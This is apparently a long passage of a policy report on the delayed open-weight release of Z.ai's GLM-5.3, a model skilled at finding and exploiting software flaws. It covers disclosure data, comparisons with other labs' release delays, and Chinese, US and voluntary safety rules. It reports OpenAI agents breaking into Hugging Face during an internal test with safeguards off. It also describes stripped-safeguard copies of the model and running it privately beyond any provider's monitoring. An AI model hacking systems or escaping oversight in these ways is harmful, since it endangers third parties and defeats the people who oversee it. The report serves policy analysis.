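GLM-5.3's main attraction is its low cost. Z.ai charges $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, and its subscriptions start at $18 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. On a set of general work tasks run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, GLM-5.3 cost $0.68 per task, compared with $2.34 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored only slightly higher. These were not security tasks, but a company that wants to scan all its code every week would notice a difference of that size.

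WIRED's *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that engineers at Vercel, a web hosting company, had tried using GLM-5.3 to scan sites for bugs. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, expected the model to be "a boon for defensive security work" because of its lower cost. WIRED quotes no figures from the test, so readers can't tell how many real flaws the model found or how many false alarms it raised.

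Z.ai also argues that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies shouldn't decide who gets them. Baptista and Chen report that the company presented the launch as a challenge to Anthropic's restricted access to Mythos 5. A small team that can't get access to restricted models like Mythos 5 gains a lot from GLM-5.3. Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the attack tasks in Irregular's tests, so it is also unlikely to refuse the team's requests.

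Most of these benefits don't depend on the weights. A developer who wants to scan public code can use Z.ai's service, which was open to subscribers from the first day. The weights matter to defenders whose code or logs must stay private. As noze observed, companies could not use the model on code that had to stay inside their own network while only the service was available. The two-week delay therefore hindered these defenders too, although they could use GLM-5.2 in the meantime.

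Defenders and attackers get the same benefits from downloading the weights. They can use the model privately, and no provider can refuse their requests or close their accounts.

### The flaws Z.ai has already found

Z.ai's best evidence that the model helps defenders is its Security Disclosure Ledger, a public register that it opened on launch day. As of August 18, it recorded 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects. Some are in the Linux kernel and widely used VMware and Apache projects, according to Axios.

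Many of the flaws are old. news.baeke.info (2026), summarising Z.ai's launch post, dates the oldest to 1981 and reports that the findings had gone undiscovered for 26.6 years on average. That average seems high, since it would date the typical flaw to around 2000, before some of the affected systems, such as Android, existed. It may cover only part of the list. Still, old flaws are good evidence of real skill, because memorising the code would not have revealed them.

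Sources disagree about how serious the flaws are. noze, which read the register itself, counts 1,097 as critical or high, and Axios reports more than 1,000 in those two classes. But SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) and the summary of the launch post describe the same 1,097 as "medium-to-high severity". The register is probably more reliable because it assigns each flaw to a class, while "medium-to-high" may be a loose translation from Chinese. If the 1,097 do include medium-severity flaws, the number that would let someone take over a system could be much smaller.

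The model had help from security experts in finding these flaws. noze reports that Clouditera Security, a Chinese firm, submitted 1,364 of the findings, or 56%. Laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities submitted 325 and 212 respectively, and the security company nsfocus submitted 205. noze therefore regards the total as the output of a disclosure programme, not of a model. The total doesn't show how many flaws a small team without such experts would find with the model.

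The number of flaws found matters less to defenders than the number confirmed, reported and repaired. Z.ai describes all 2,436 as verified after expert review, but its own partners took part in that work, and outsiders can check only what it has published. On August 18, the register listed 53 findings as disclosed and 2,383 as under embargo, meaning Z.ai was keeping their details secret. Researchers usually do this to give maintainers time to repair a flaw. The published totals do not include how many of the embargoed flaws Z.ai had reported to maintainers or how many the maintainers had fixed.

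Anthropic's figures give some idea of how long repairs take. By November 2, 2026, it had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, or 12% (Anthropic, 2026). This was nearly seven months after it announced Mythos Preview, one of the models it uses to find vulnerabilities. The true share is probably higher, since maintainers may repair a flaw without telling Anthropic. Some of the reports may also have been only days old. If maintainers had fixed the same share of Z.ai's findings, about 300 would be repaired and more than 2,100 would still be open.

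Security researchers commonly give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, more than six times as long as Z.ai's two-week delay. Most of the embargoed flaws were therefore probably still unfixed on August 28, when anyone could download a model that had helped find them. Even without seeing the secret part of the register, an attacker might find some of the same flaws by running GLM-5.3 on the same projects. Z.ai's partners may also have found some of the flaws with GLM-5.2, which was already public, so delaying GLM-5.3 could not stop attackers from finding those the same way.

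Waiting for every flaw to be repaired would have delayed the weights for many months, perhaps indefinitely. Z.ai could instead have waited only for repairs to the most dangerous flaws in the most widely used programs. That would probably have taken longer than two weeks, but outsiders could have checked whether the delay had achieved its purpose.

### OpenVuln and Open Source Shield

Z.ai launched two efforts to use the model for cyber defence. The OpenVuln service uses GLM-5.3 to scan code repositories for vulnerabilities. Open Source Shield is a broader programme, under which Z.ai promised to audit selected open-source projects, give people access to the model for defensive work and add code-auditing functions to ZCode, its programming tool. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI compared the programme to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted scheme for defenders, but "with Chinese characteristics",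 because it treats openness as an advantage.

Both efforts make it easier to find flaws, but that may no longer be the hardest part of securing software. Someone still has to check each report, write a fix that doesn't break anything else and publish it, and in open-source projects that person is often a volunteer. noze warns that a team that adopts such a tool without planning for the checking will produce more reports but won't improve its security. Open Source Shield would help maintainers more if Z.ai also supplied tested fixes.

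Z.ai also has a commercial interest in the release. Maintainers who try the free audit may go on to subscribe to ZCode, and attention to the company's models has helped its share price. By late June, its shares had risen more than 2,000% from their January listing as GLM-5.2 drew notice, according to KrASIA. But they fell 3.6% on the day GLM-5.3 launched.

### The case that attackers gain more

Within three days of the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a warning titled *The Defender's Window*. He argues that almost every company has serious unnoticed weaknesses, such as old bugs, forgotten permissions and leaked passwords, and that AI makes these easier to find and exploit, as the Hugging Face breach showed. OpenAI had tried to give defenders a head start by offering its strongest cyber abilities only to people it trusted, but other companies were releasing open-weight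 models a few months behind. Brockman expected one due at the end of August to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". His post doesn't name GLM-5.3, but it linked to the model's launch page, according to DeepLearning.AI.

Brockman does not think attackers will keep the advantage. He expects AI to write much safer code and to prove mathematically that important programs are secure. In one small example, he asked ChatGPT to check his personal website, and it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them in the next hour. He thought many of them were harmless by themselves.

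A personal website is easy to secure because one person owns it and can approve every change at once. A flaw in the Linux kernel stays dangerous until maintainers repair it and the owners of a huge number of machines install the update. The "window" in Brockman's title is the time defenders have to do this work before attackers have equally good tools. His dispute with Z.ai is therefore mostly about who should have the tools during that time.

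OpenAI would profit if companies followed Brockman's advice. He recommends its programming tool, Codex, and its trusted-access programme, but acknowledges that competitors offer alternatives. OpenAI also used his post's title for a September 3 keynote, which it advertised on its *Intelligence at Work* page for businesses. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Exec* mocked the company for recommending more AI weeks after its own models had broken into Hugging Face, but granted that Brockman might be right.

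In Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3, Fasano and colleagues judged that the model's lax safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors", and added that defenders could benefit from the same abilities. Anthropic also found that GLM-5.3 builds exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview. That finding rests on 410 attempts, according to Blanco, and the gap of six successes between the models could easily be due to chance.

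The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash may be more worrying. The French news site Le Fil IA (2026), in an AI-written summary of an article in The Decoder, reports that Anthropic used Flash to build a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. That figure is third-hand and may leave out the cost of failed attempts. But Z.ai announced no safety review for Flash, and more people can run it. If Flash can build such an attack, Z.ai delayed the larger model while releasing a smaller one that posed some of the same danger.

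Anthropic sells a competing model and has a reason to stress safeguards, just as Z.ai has a reason to stress openness. Their interests don't settle which of them is right. Comparing what defenders and attackers could do before and after August 28 is more useful.

Large companies gained the least, since many could already use stronger closed models and some had joined the restricted schemes. Small defenders who could not join gained a good deal, as did attackers whom the closed providers had been refusing or banning. The attackers can put the model to use faster than the small defenders, because a small team that finds a flaw in someone else's software has to wait for the repair, while an attacker can exploit the flaw without waiting.

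### Nobody to close the account

A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse and act on it. In 2025, Anthropic found attackers using Claude for large-scale espionage. It expanded its detection systems, built better classifiers to flag malicious activity and published the case so that others could prepare. This kind of oversight is far from perfect, since the attackers had made considerable progress before Anthropic stopped them. But it gave investigators a record of the attackers' requests and let Anthropic cut off their access.

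An attacker who runs GLM-5.3 privately leaves no such record with a provider and has no account that a provider could close. Le Fil IA also reports that people are already sharing versions of the model with its restrictions removed, so an attacker may not need to do the retraining.

The Hugging Face breach complicates this argument, because closed access protects outsiders only when the company keeps its own models contained. The agents that broke in were closed models under OpenAI's control. OpenAI had deliberately turned off the safeguards for its test, and its monitoring did not stop the attack in time.

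### What it takes to run the model

Even the smallest compressed version of GLM-5.3 needs 217 gigabytes of memory to run privately. This keeps some attackers away, but probably not the most dangerous ones.

noze describes a way around even that. Like many large models, GLM-5.3 consists mostly of specialised blocks called experts, and it uses only 8 of 256 in each layer for any one token. A program called colibri keeps the parts that every token needs in memory and reads the experts from disk as the model calls on them. It ran GLM-5.2 on about 25 gigabytes of memory, and GLM-5.3 has the same architecture, so the method should work for it too.

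| Way to run GLM-5.3 | What it takes | Who can see the requests |
|---|---|---|
| Full version on private hardware | About 1.5 TB of memory | Only the user |
| Smallest compressed version | 217 GB of memory | Only the user |
| Reading the experts from disk | About 25 GB of memory, based on GLM-5.2 | Only the user |
| Z.ai's own service | From $18 a month | Z.ai |

Reading the weights from disk is very slow. If a home computer produced one token per second this way, it would need more than nine days to write the roughly 828,000 tokens that GLM-5.3 could write in two hours at the speed Z.ai assumed for ExploitGym. A patient attacker might accept that delay for a single target, but not for an attack that has to react to defenders.

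A state agency or a well-funded criminal group can buy the hardware or rent a large server. Unskilled attackers are more likely to use a hosted service, which is cheap but lets the host see their activity. The hardware barrier therefore most hinders the people who would probably do the least damage. It also hinders the small defensive teams that Z.ai wants to help. Hugging Face already had powerful servers when it needed GLM-5.2, but a small company might have to send its attack logs to a host and lose the privacy that made the open weights attractive.

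Running these models is getting easier. Flash has 320 billion parameters, so compressing it as much as the smallest copy of GLM-5.3 would shrink it to about 92 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of some expensive desktop computers. Users also need less technical skill, because Unsloth's *GLM 5.3 GGUF* page offers compressed copies of the larger model, instructions and a desktop program for running it.

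### Has anyone used it in an attack?

Lambert noted on October 6 that no serious attack with GLM-5.3 had been publicly documented. None seems to have been widely reported in the rest of October or in November either, though this is less certain.

Attackers were already using other open models. In the week of the GLM-5.3 launch, researchers at the security company Dream reported that open-source AI agents had taken part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. The weights were not yet out, so the attackers could not have been running a private copy of GLM-5.3. In September, OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* warned that AI agents could now carry out long operations "by abusing increasingly available open-weight models". This warning is about open models in general and does not establish that anyone has used GLM-5.3 this way.

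The lack of known cases is limited reassurance, because victims can rarely identify the model behind an intrusion. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events and an AI system to analyse them, but it still did not know which model had attacked it when it disclosed the breach on July 16. OpenAI discovered its connection to the attack only after its own investigation. According to a timeline Willison compiled from an OpenAI video, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. If an attacker used a private copy of GLM-5.3, no provider would be able to find the connection and contact the victim.

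## How does the delay compare with what other AI companies do?

AI companies have held back models on safety grounds since at least 2019. Z.ai's two-week delay is short by comparison, but the cases also differ in what each company withheld and what it published afterwards.

| Model | What the company withheld | For how long | Stated reason | Who had access meanwhile | Evidence published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
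| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | The larger versions | About nine months | Misuse to produce deceptive text | A few research groups | Two reports on misuse and detection |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, 2025) | The whole model | 25 days after the postponement | More safety tests | No public access | A study of worst-case misuse |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026) | General access | No end date | Skill at cyberattacks | Project Glasswing partners | A system card (safety report) |
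| GPT-5.5-Cyber (OpenAI, 2026) | A version that refuses less | No end date | Misuse by attackers | Verified defenders | Benchmark scores |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, July 2026) | Weights | 10 days | No safety reason known | Subscribers | Government test results, before the weights came out |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai, August 2026) | Weights | 14 days | Skill at cyberattacks | Subscribers, with some functions for selected partners | Benchmark scores, nothing on the review |
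| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, October 2026) | Weights | About 12 days | None given with the date | App and API users | Exploit scores with and without a safety measure |
| GLM-5.4 (Z.ai, November 2026) | Weights | 12 days so far, as of December 5 | Safety hardening | Subscribers, then API users | Nothing on the review so far |

### Restricted access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not put it on sale. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that Anthropic instead launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to the model for defensive work. Chmura expected such models to shorten the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it, and expected attackers to exploit more known but unpatched flaws over the following months. Restricting the model gives defenders a chance to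 repair some of those flaws first. Anthropic set no date for ending the restriction.

Z.ai planned a similar launch, giving selected partners access first and others later. Baptista and Chen describe Z.ai's wording as echoing Project Glasswing. But Anthropic never promised to publish its model's weights, so it can still cut off a partner that misuses the model.

OpenAI lets the public use GPT-5.5 but reserves GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests, for verified defenders. It has improved the restricted model's security skills while vetting users. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive and more capable in June, and that the model beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

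Holding a model back may achieve less than its maker hopes. Axios points out that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos.

### Two earlier delays at OpenAI

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, about one five-hundredth as many as GLM-5.3. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text, so it first released only a small version. It released larger ones in May and August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, outside research groups studied how people might misuse the model and how to detect text it generated, and OpenAI published two reports.

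OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduate students had already published their own copy of the full model in August, so the last three months of the delay probably achieved little. Still, releasing the sizes one by one let OpenAI see how people used a weaker model before it published a stronger one. Z.ai staged its release by type of user instead, and the public weights went from GLM-5.2 to the full GLM-5.3 in one step.

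OpenAI's delay of gpt-oss is a closer precedent. On July 11, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2, as Vector Engineering Lab notes. He said OpenAI needed more safety tests and did not know how long they would take. OpenAI released the weights on August 5.

OpenAI and Z.ai each delayed an irreversible release of model weights by a few weeks, for broadly the same reason. Unlike Z.ai, OpenAI did not set an end date for its delay. It also published its study of how dangerous gpt-oss became after hostile retraining, so outsiders could examine the evidence and dispute the decision.

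### Was it a first for China?

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to the best of Wagner's knowledge, there was no earlier case of a Chinese lab "publicly justifying a delayed open release of model weights with safety considerations". The claim covers only Chinese companies and reasons they gave in public, so OpenAI's two delays don't contradict it.

The most obvious possible counterexample is Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out a month before GLM-5.3. Moonshot unveiled K3 on July 17 and set July 27 as the date for the weights, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Willison (2026) confirmed in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that it kept to that date. A countdown page on Hugging Face, *Upcoming release* (2026), advertised the model's architecture and offered an email alert, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI to make Kimi K3 available for public download*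 (2026) mentioned a technical report to come, but neither gave a safety reason for the wait.

Z.ai's own earlier gaps don't seem to have had a safety reason either, so Wagner's statement is consistent with the best-known cases. The statement would be hard to prove, because China's national supercomputing platform alone lists more than 2,300 open-source models (Zhao, 2026, *智谱GLM-5.4上线国家超算互联网*), and a small developer could have delayed one without attracting much notice.

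Outsiders nevertheless learned more about K3 before its weights came out than about GLM-5.3. The British and American government institutes published their assessment of K3's hacking skills on July 23, according to Forkast, four days before anyone could download the model. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came 20 days after the release. Moonshot may deserve no credit for the earlier assessment, since the institutes could have tested K3 through its public service. But defenders who read it had a few days' warning.

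### Telling a safety delay from an ordinary gap

Developers often launch a model on their own service before they publish the weights, sometimes for routine reasons. Preparing the files and documentation takes time, and hosting companies and chip makers need time to support the model. For example, Huawei had announced support for running Kimi K3.1 Pro on its chips by the time Moonshot released the weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

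The length of the GLM-5.3 delay is hard to interpret because Z.ai might have needed much of the two weeks even without a safety review. GLM-5.2's weights followed three days after subscribers got the model, so by that standard the review added 11 days. Compared with the ten-day gap for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, it added only four. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on October 23 and promised the weights by November 4, 12 days later. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announces that date in its introduction but gives no reason for the wait.

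A better test is whether the company did something for safety that affected what it released. Moonshot did, though it gave no safety reason for its schedule. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of K3.1 Pro. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5%.

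The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solved 81%, compared with 33.3% for K3, so it kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. If the cuts were meant to keep the model from becoming good at attacks, they mostly didn't work.

Moonshot's stated aim was more modest: to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models could do. It reported that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above that model to below it. The test is Moonshot's own, and its scores aren't comparable with GLM-5.3's on ExploitBench, but outsiders can at least see what the cuts achieved, which they can't do for Z.ai's hardening.

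The rule weakens each time a company breaks it, because every other company can then release an equally dangerous model and still comply. Releasing the GLM-5.3 weights in August would probably have broken the rule.

Moonshot's figures are also relevant to the open question of whether GLM-5.3's skill at exploits comes from its security tasks. Moonshot still saw most of the improvement after removing cyberattack material, which suggests that much of it came from general training on long technical tasks. But the cuts may have missed some relevant material, and Z.ai's training may have worked differently.

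### Was it good for business?

A delay can also increase subscription sales, because until the weights are released, no other host can offer the model and customers have to pay its maker. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 in November, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison had to sign up for a Coding Plan to try it (Willison 2026, *GLM-5.4*).

But Z.ai did not need a safety reason to keep exclusive access for a while. Moonshot had ten days of exclusive access to K3 without giving one. Such a period can also be worth little to a company short of computing power. Scientific American reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after the K3 launch because it couldn't serve them, when it still had a week of exclusive access left. Z.ai also had something to lose from waiting, since many of its potential foreign customers use GLM models only through American hosts.

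Publicity is a more plausible motive. After April, a comparison with Mythos had become a selling point in China. The Chinese security company 360 said in June that its Tulongfeng system had matched Mythos at finding vulnerabilities, Baptista and Chen report. Announcing that a model is too good at hacking to release immediately advertises it effectively. It also attracts criticism, but the attention may outweigh that for a company whose share price responds to benchmark scores.

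OpenAI faced the same suspicion in 2025. In a Hacker News thread started by martinald (2025), *OpenAI delays launch of open-weight model*, one commenter wondered whether talk of safety tests was a marketing scheme. Another said that Moonshot had just released Kimi K2, an excellent open model, and that OpenAI couldn't follow it with a mediocre one. Both were guessing without inside knowledge. OpenAI's later study showed that it had done serious safety work, though this doesn't rule out a commercial motive.

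The same could be true of Z.ai. Outside testers confirmed that the model was good at attacks, so the company had a sound reason to pause, whatever else it hoped to gain.

### Counting from the end of training

The table measures each wait from the day a company announced its model, or for gpt-oss from the day OpenAI postponed the release. It leaves out the time before that, when American and Chinese companies may differ most. Lambert estimated that Z.ai probably takes days to release a finished model, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months. In Lambert's view, Chinese companies improve their models' benchmark scores during the time that American companies spend on pre-release testing. Lambert thought this was probably the main reason Chinese companies stay so close to the leaders.

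Lambert gave no dates for particular models, but for Z.ai the estimate fits what Zixuan Li said in 2025 about releasing weights within hours of finishing a model. If GLM-5.3 was only a few days old when it launched, the public had its weights less than three weeks after Z.ai finished it. A closed American model that launches with no announced delay may have had several times as much testing. Counting only announced delays would make Z.ai look more cautious than the American company, when it may be less cautious.

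The pause was long by Z.ai's standards, however. A company that usually releases a model within days loses more of its lead by waiting two weeks than one that usually takes months. Lambert also worried that fast releases could add to the pressure to release quickly. If companies come to need user data to improve their next model, those that release sooner will improve sooner, and each safety review will set a company back further.

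Developers don't spend all the months before a launch on safety, and a model can do harm before it is released. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of an internal test that included an unreleased prototype. Still, a long period before release gives testers time to find a problem and developers time to fix it.

### GLM-5.4

After the August delay, Z.ai also held back the weights of its next flagship, GLM-5.4, when it launched the model on November 23, 2026. All Coding Plan subscribers could use it immediately. *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域* (Luo, 2026) reports that Z.ai said it would open the API after a safety assessment and planned to release the weights responsibly. The English launch post, which Willison quotes, makes the release of the weights conditional on "completing necessary safety hardening".

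Z.ai gave no date this time. That is an improvement on August, because the company can keep testing until it is satisfied without breaking a promise. But without a date, nobody can tell when the company is late. Z.ai could withhold the weights for months for commercial reasons and still describe the delay as hardening.

GLM-5.4's API opened on December 2 at the previous model's price, according to ITHome's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). That was nine days after the launch, compared with about four days for GLM-5.3. The opening implies that Z.ai had finished its safety assessment, but the company does not appear to have published the results. On December 3, the model was also available through the national supercomputing platform.

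The API restriction was weaker than it sounded. Willison found that the Coding Plan and the regular API used the same interface, and that a subscriber's key gave access to GLM-5.4 from the first day. Anyone who bought a subscription could therefore connect their own software to the model while Z.ai was still assessing whether to open the API. The company could at least monitor those requests and close accounts.

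As of December 5, 12 days after the launch, Z.ai does not appear to have released the weights. GLM-5.3 took longer than that, so it is too early to call the release slow.

There is also little public information about what the hardening must address. GLM-5.4 uses what Z.ai calls a Loop Transformer, which runs some of its layers several times for each step of a reply, allowing more computation without adding parameters. Z.ai says the model, with about 750 billion parameters, performs like one with two to three trillion. But Song (2026) points out in *즈푸 GLM-5.4, 7,500억 파라미터로 2조~3조급 성능 주장…수치는 30B 모델뿐* that the only figures behind this claim came from a test model with 30 billion parameters.

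If the claim is right, people who already have enough memory for GLM-5.3 could probably hold GLM-5.4 too, though it might run more slowly, and they would get a much stronger model. It is unclear whether it is also much better at attacks. In August, Z.ai published exploit scores alongside its warning, so readers could see why it was worried.

Z.ai may soon have another release to review. *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* (Lü, 2026) reports that management expected to launch GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, in December. It would be four times as large as the current models and much harder to run privately. If GLM-5.5 arrives before the GLM-5.4 weights do, Z.ai will have less commercial reason to hold back the older model, and any further delay in releasing those weights will be easier to attribute to safety.

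## What rules applied, and how have governments responded?

No known law required Z.ai to review GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights, so the two-week delay was voluntary unless officials privately asked for it. The Chinese government could have stopped the release, but its AI rules mostly concern the output of chatbots offered to the public. American law limits what US firms can sell to Z.ai but does not cover what Z.ai publishes. The European Union has rules for unusually capable models, but whether they apply to GLM-5.3 may depend on how much computing power Z.ai used to train it, which the company has not disclosed.

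### China's rules for AI services

China has no general AI law. The National People's Congress, its legislature, included one in its 2025 and 2026 work plans but has not published a draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. A new article in the Cybersecurity Law requires the state to support AI innovation and strengthen supervision of the risks, but sets no detailed duties for companies.

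The main binding rules are China's 2023 measures on generative AI services. Developers must submit documentation and pass a security assessment before they offer an AI product to the public, according to *Red Lines*, a report for the Washington think tank CNAS (Remler, 2026). The measures also require AI systems to "reflect socialist core values". Control of information was a central goal of such rules, according to the Carnegie Endowment's account of how they came about (2023). The technical standard for the assessment lists 31 risks, nearly all to do with content, discrimination or people's rights, so a model could probably pass even if it were very good at attacking browsers.

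The measures also exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Z.ai needed clearance for its own chatbot, but uploading model weights to Hugging Face is not obviously a service to the Chinese public, especially since China blocks the site.

Two newer documents are more relevant. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a Chinese standards committee published in September 2025, covers the risk that criminals will turn open models into harmful ones. But it is guidance and sets no level of hacking ability at which a developer should withhold a model's weights. In April 2026, the industry ministry and nine other agencies issued trial rules on ethics reviews of AI research. According to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, these rules extend a system in which institutions are primarily responsible for reviewing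 themselves. If Z.ai carried out an ethics review of GLM-5.3, it does not appear to have published the result.

### Who must hear about the flaws?

Chinese law regulates the flaws that GLM-5.3 finds more strictly than the model itself. Under rules in force since September 2021, a company that makes a network product must report any flaw in it to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. Outsiders who find a flaw don't have this duty, but the rules encourage them to report it to several official databases. The Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, runs one of these databases through its China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center.

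Z.ai and its partners found most of their 2,436 flaws in other people's software, so the rules did not require them to give the state the whole list. But the rules generally bar people who find flaws from publishing the details before the maker has a fix, and they bar them from giving unpublished details to any foreign organisation except the maker. Z.ai could therefore warn the maintainers of the Linux kernel, but it could not share its embargoed findings with CAISI or an American security firm.

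In practice, the state may expect more than the written rules require. In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company discovered Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in widely used Apache software. The company told Apache but was slow to tell the industry ministry, which suspended it from an information-sharing partnership for six months. Any Chinese company that finds thousands of flaws has reason to keep that penalty in mind. Some of Z.ai's partners, including Venustech and nsfocus, have also been official suppliers to the state security ministry's database.

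Chinese intelligence agencies might therefore learn of serious flaws before maintainers fix them. No public evidence shows that this happened with Z.ai's list. Z.ai could address the concern by saying which government bodies, if any, received its findings and whether the maintainers received them first.

The 2021 rules also prohibit publishing tools made specifically to attack networks by exploiting flaws. This is perhaps the closest Chinese law came to covering the weights, but GLM-5.3 is a general programming model with many legitimate uses, so it would be hard to classify as such a tool.

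### Encouragement and export controls

Chinese officials encouraged open models in public that summer while discussing limits on them in private. Xi Jinping called in a speech for seizing a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open source" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The technology analyst Ben Thompson suspected that the speech influenced Alibaba's decision to release the weights of Qwen 3.8 Max in July, after keeping the previous version closed.

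The commerce ministry led the private talks, which began in June and involved companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. By July 8, policy analysts were warning that the rules might soon change as models like GLM-5.2 caught up with the leaders, Shen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post article *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*.

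Z.ai was therefore taking part in talks about restricting its own releases shortly before it launched GLM-5.3. It may have chosen a public safety review partly to show officials that companies could manage the risk themselves, though this is a guess.

On October 16, the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to the commerce ministry's explanation in iFeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the proposal would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and require a licence to export technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. The ministry says it fears that criminals or other non-state groups could use such technology against critical infrastructure.

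The treatment of a restricted model would depend on how it leaves the country:

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| A new open-source release | Automatic licence |
| Installation on a customer's servers abroad | Licence needed |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
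| API, app or website | Outside the controls |

The draft rules do not cover GLM-5.3 because its weights were already public. Even if they had been in force in August, they would probably not have delayed the release, because the ministry says companies with an automatic licence could in effect export as soon as they file.

The prohibited category includes technology for generating malicious code, and GLM-5.3 can write working exploits, which are arguably malicious code. Under Chinese law, companies can get a licence only for restricted technology, so the automatic licence may not cover GLM-5.3 if officials class it as prohibited. The outcome would depend on the technical definitions in the final list and on how officials apply them.

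The draft also restricts exports of models with more than two trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion but is much worse than GLM-5.3 at building exploits, so size is a poor guide to the danger of a model being used for that purpose.

Because open source is exempt, a Chinese company would need a licence to install a restricted model for one foreign bank, which it could vet, but could give the same model to everyone in the world with automatic approval. The exemption makes sense as industrial policy, since China wants developers everywhere to build on its models, but it makes less sense as a way to keep hacking tools from criminals.

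The ministries took comments until November 15, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance and decide for themselves whether a product is covered. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered open releases by October 22. Z.ai may have to do the same before it releases the GLM-5.4 weights. Registering would give the ministry more advance notice of the release than any known Chinese rule required in August.

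### What Zhipu promised in Seoul

In May 2024, Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul.

Each signatory promised to assess the risks of its most capable models before deploying them, to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain what it would do if a model reached a threshold. It promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not bring the risk back below the threshold. The companies were to publish safety frameworks covering these commitments by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

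Z.ai does not appear to have published a safety framework. In December 2025, the evaluation group METR listed 12 companies that had, and Z.ai was not among them. Such a framework would have given outsiders much of the information they lack for judging the August review.

The commitments are voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them. They allow a company to withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive business information, but that exception could hardly justify publishing no thresholds at all. Z.ai might object that the commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and that GLM-5.3 was a few months behind. Its launch post for the model, which began with the words "Frontier Coding", would weaken that argument.

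Many other developers also publish little. Antipov's (2026) article on Chinese developers for the Russian site SecurityLab, *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, reports that only nine of 857 releases had a public risk assessment before launch. By that measure, Z.ai did more than most developers by announcing a review, but GLM-5.3 would still not count as a release with a public risk assessment before launch.

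### The United States

The US Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List in January 2025, saying the company's AI research helped to modernise China's military. Zhipu said this had no factual basis. The listing requires companies to get a licence before they supply Zhipu with American goods, software or technology, and the department normally refuses to grant one. Remler writes that no Chinese AI developer has faced US sanctions since 2024, which seems to conflict with Zhipu's 2025 listing unless he was not counting the Entity List.

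The listing made it harder for Z.ai to buy advanced chips, but it does not stop Americans from downloading or hosting the company's models. It may also have made a better safety review harder, because an American security firm might have needed a licence to send Z.ai unpublished technical information, such as ways to get past the model's safeguards.

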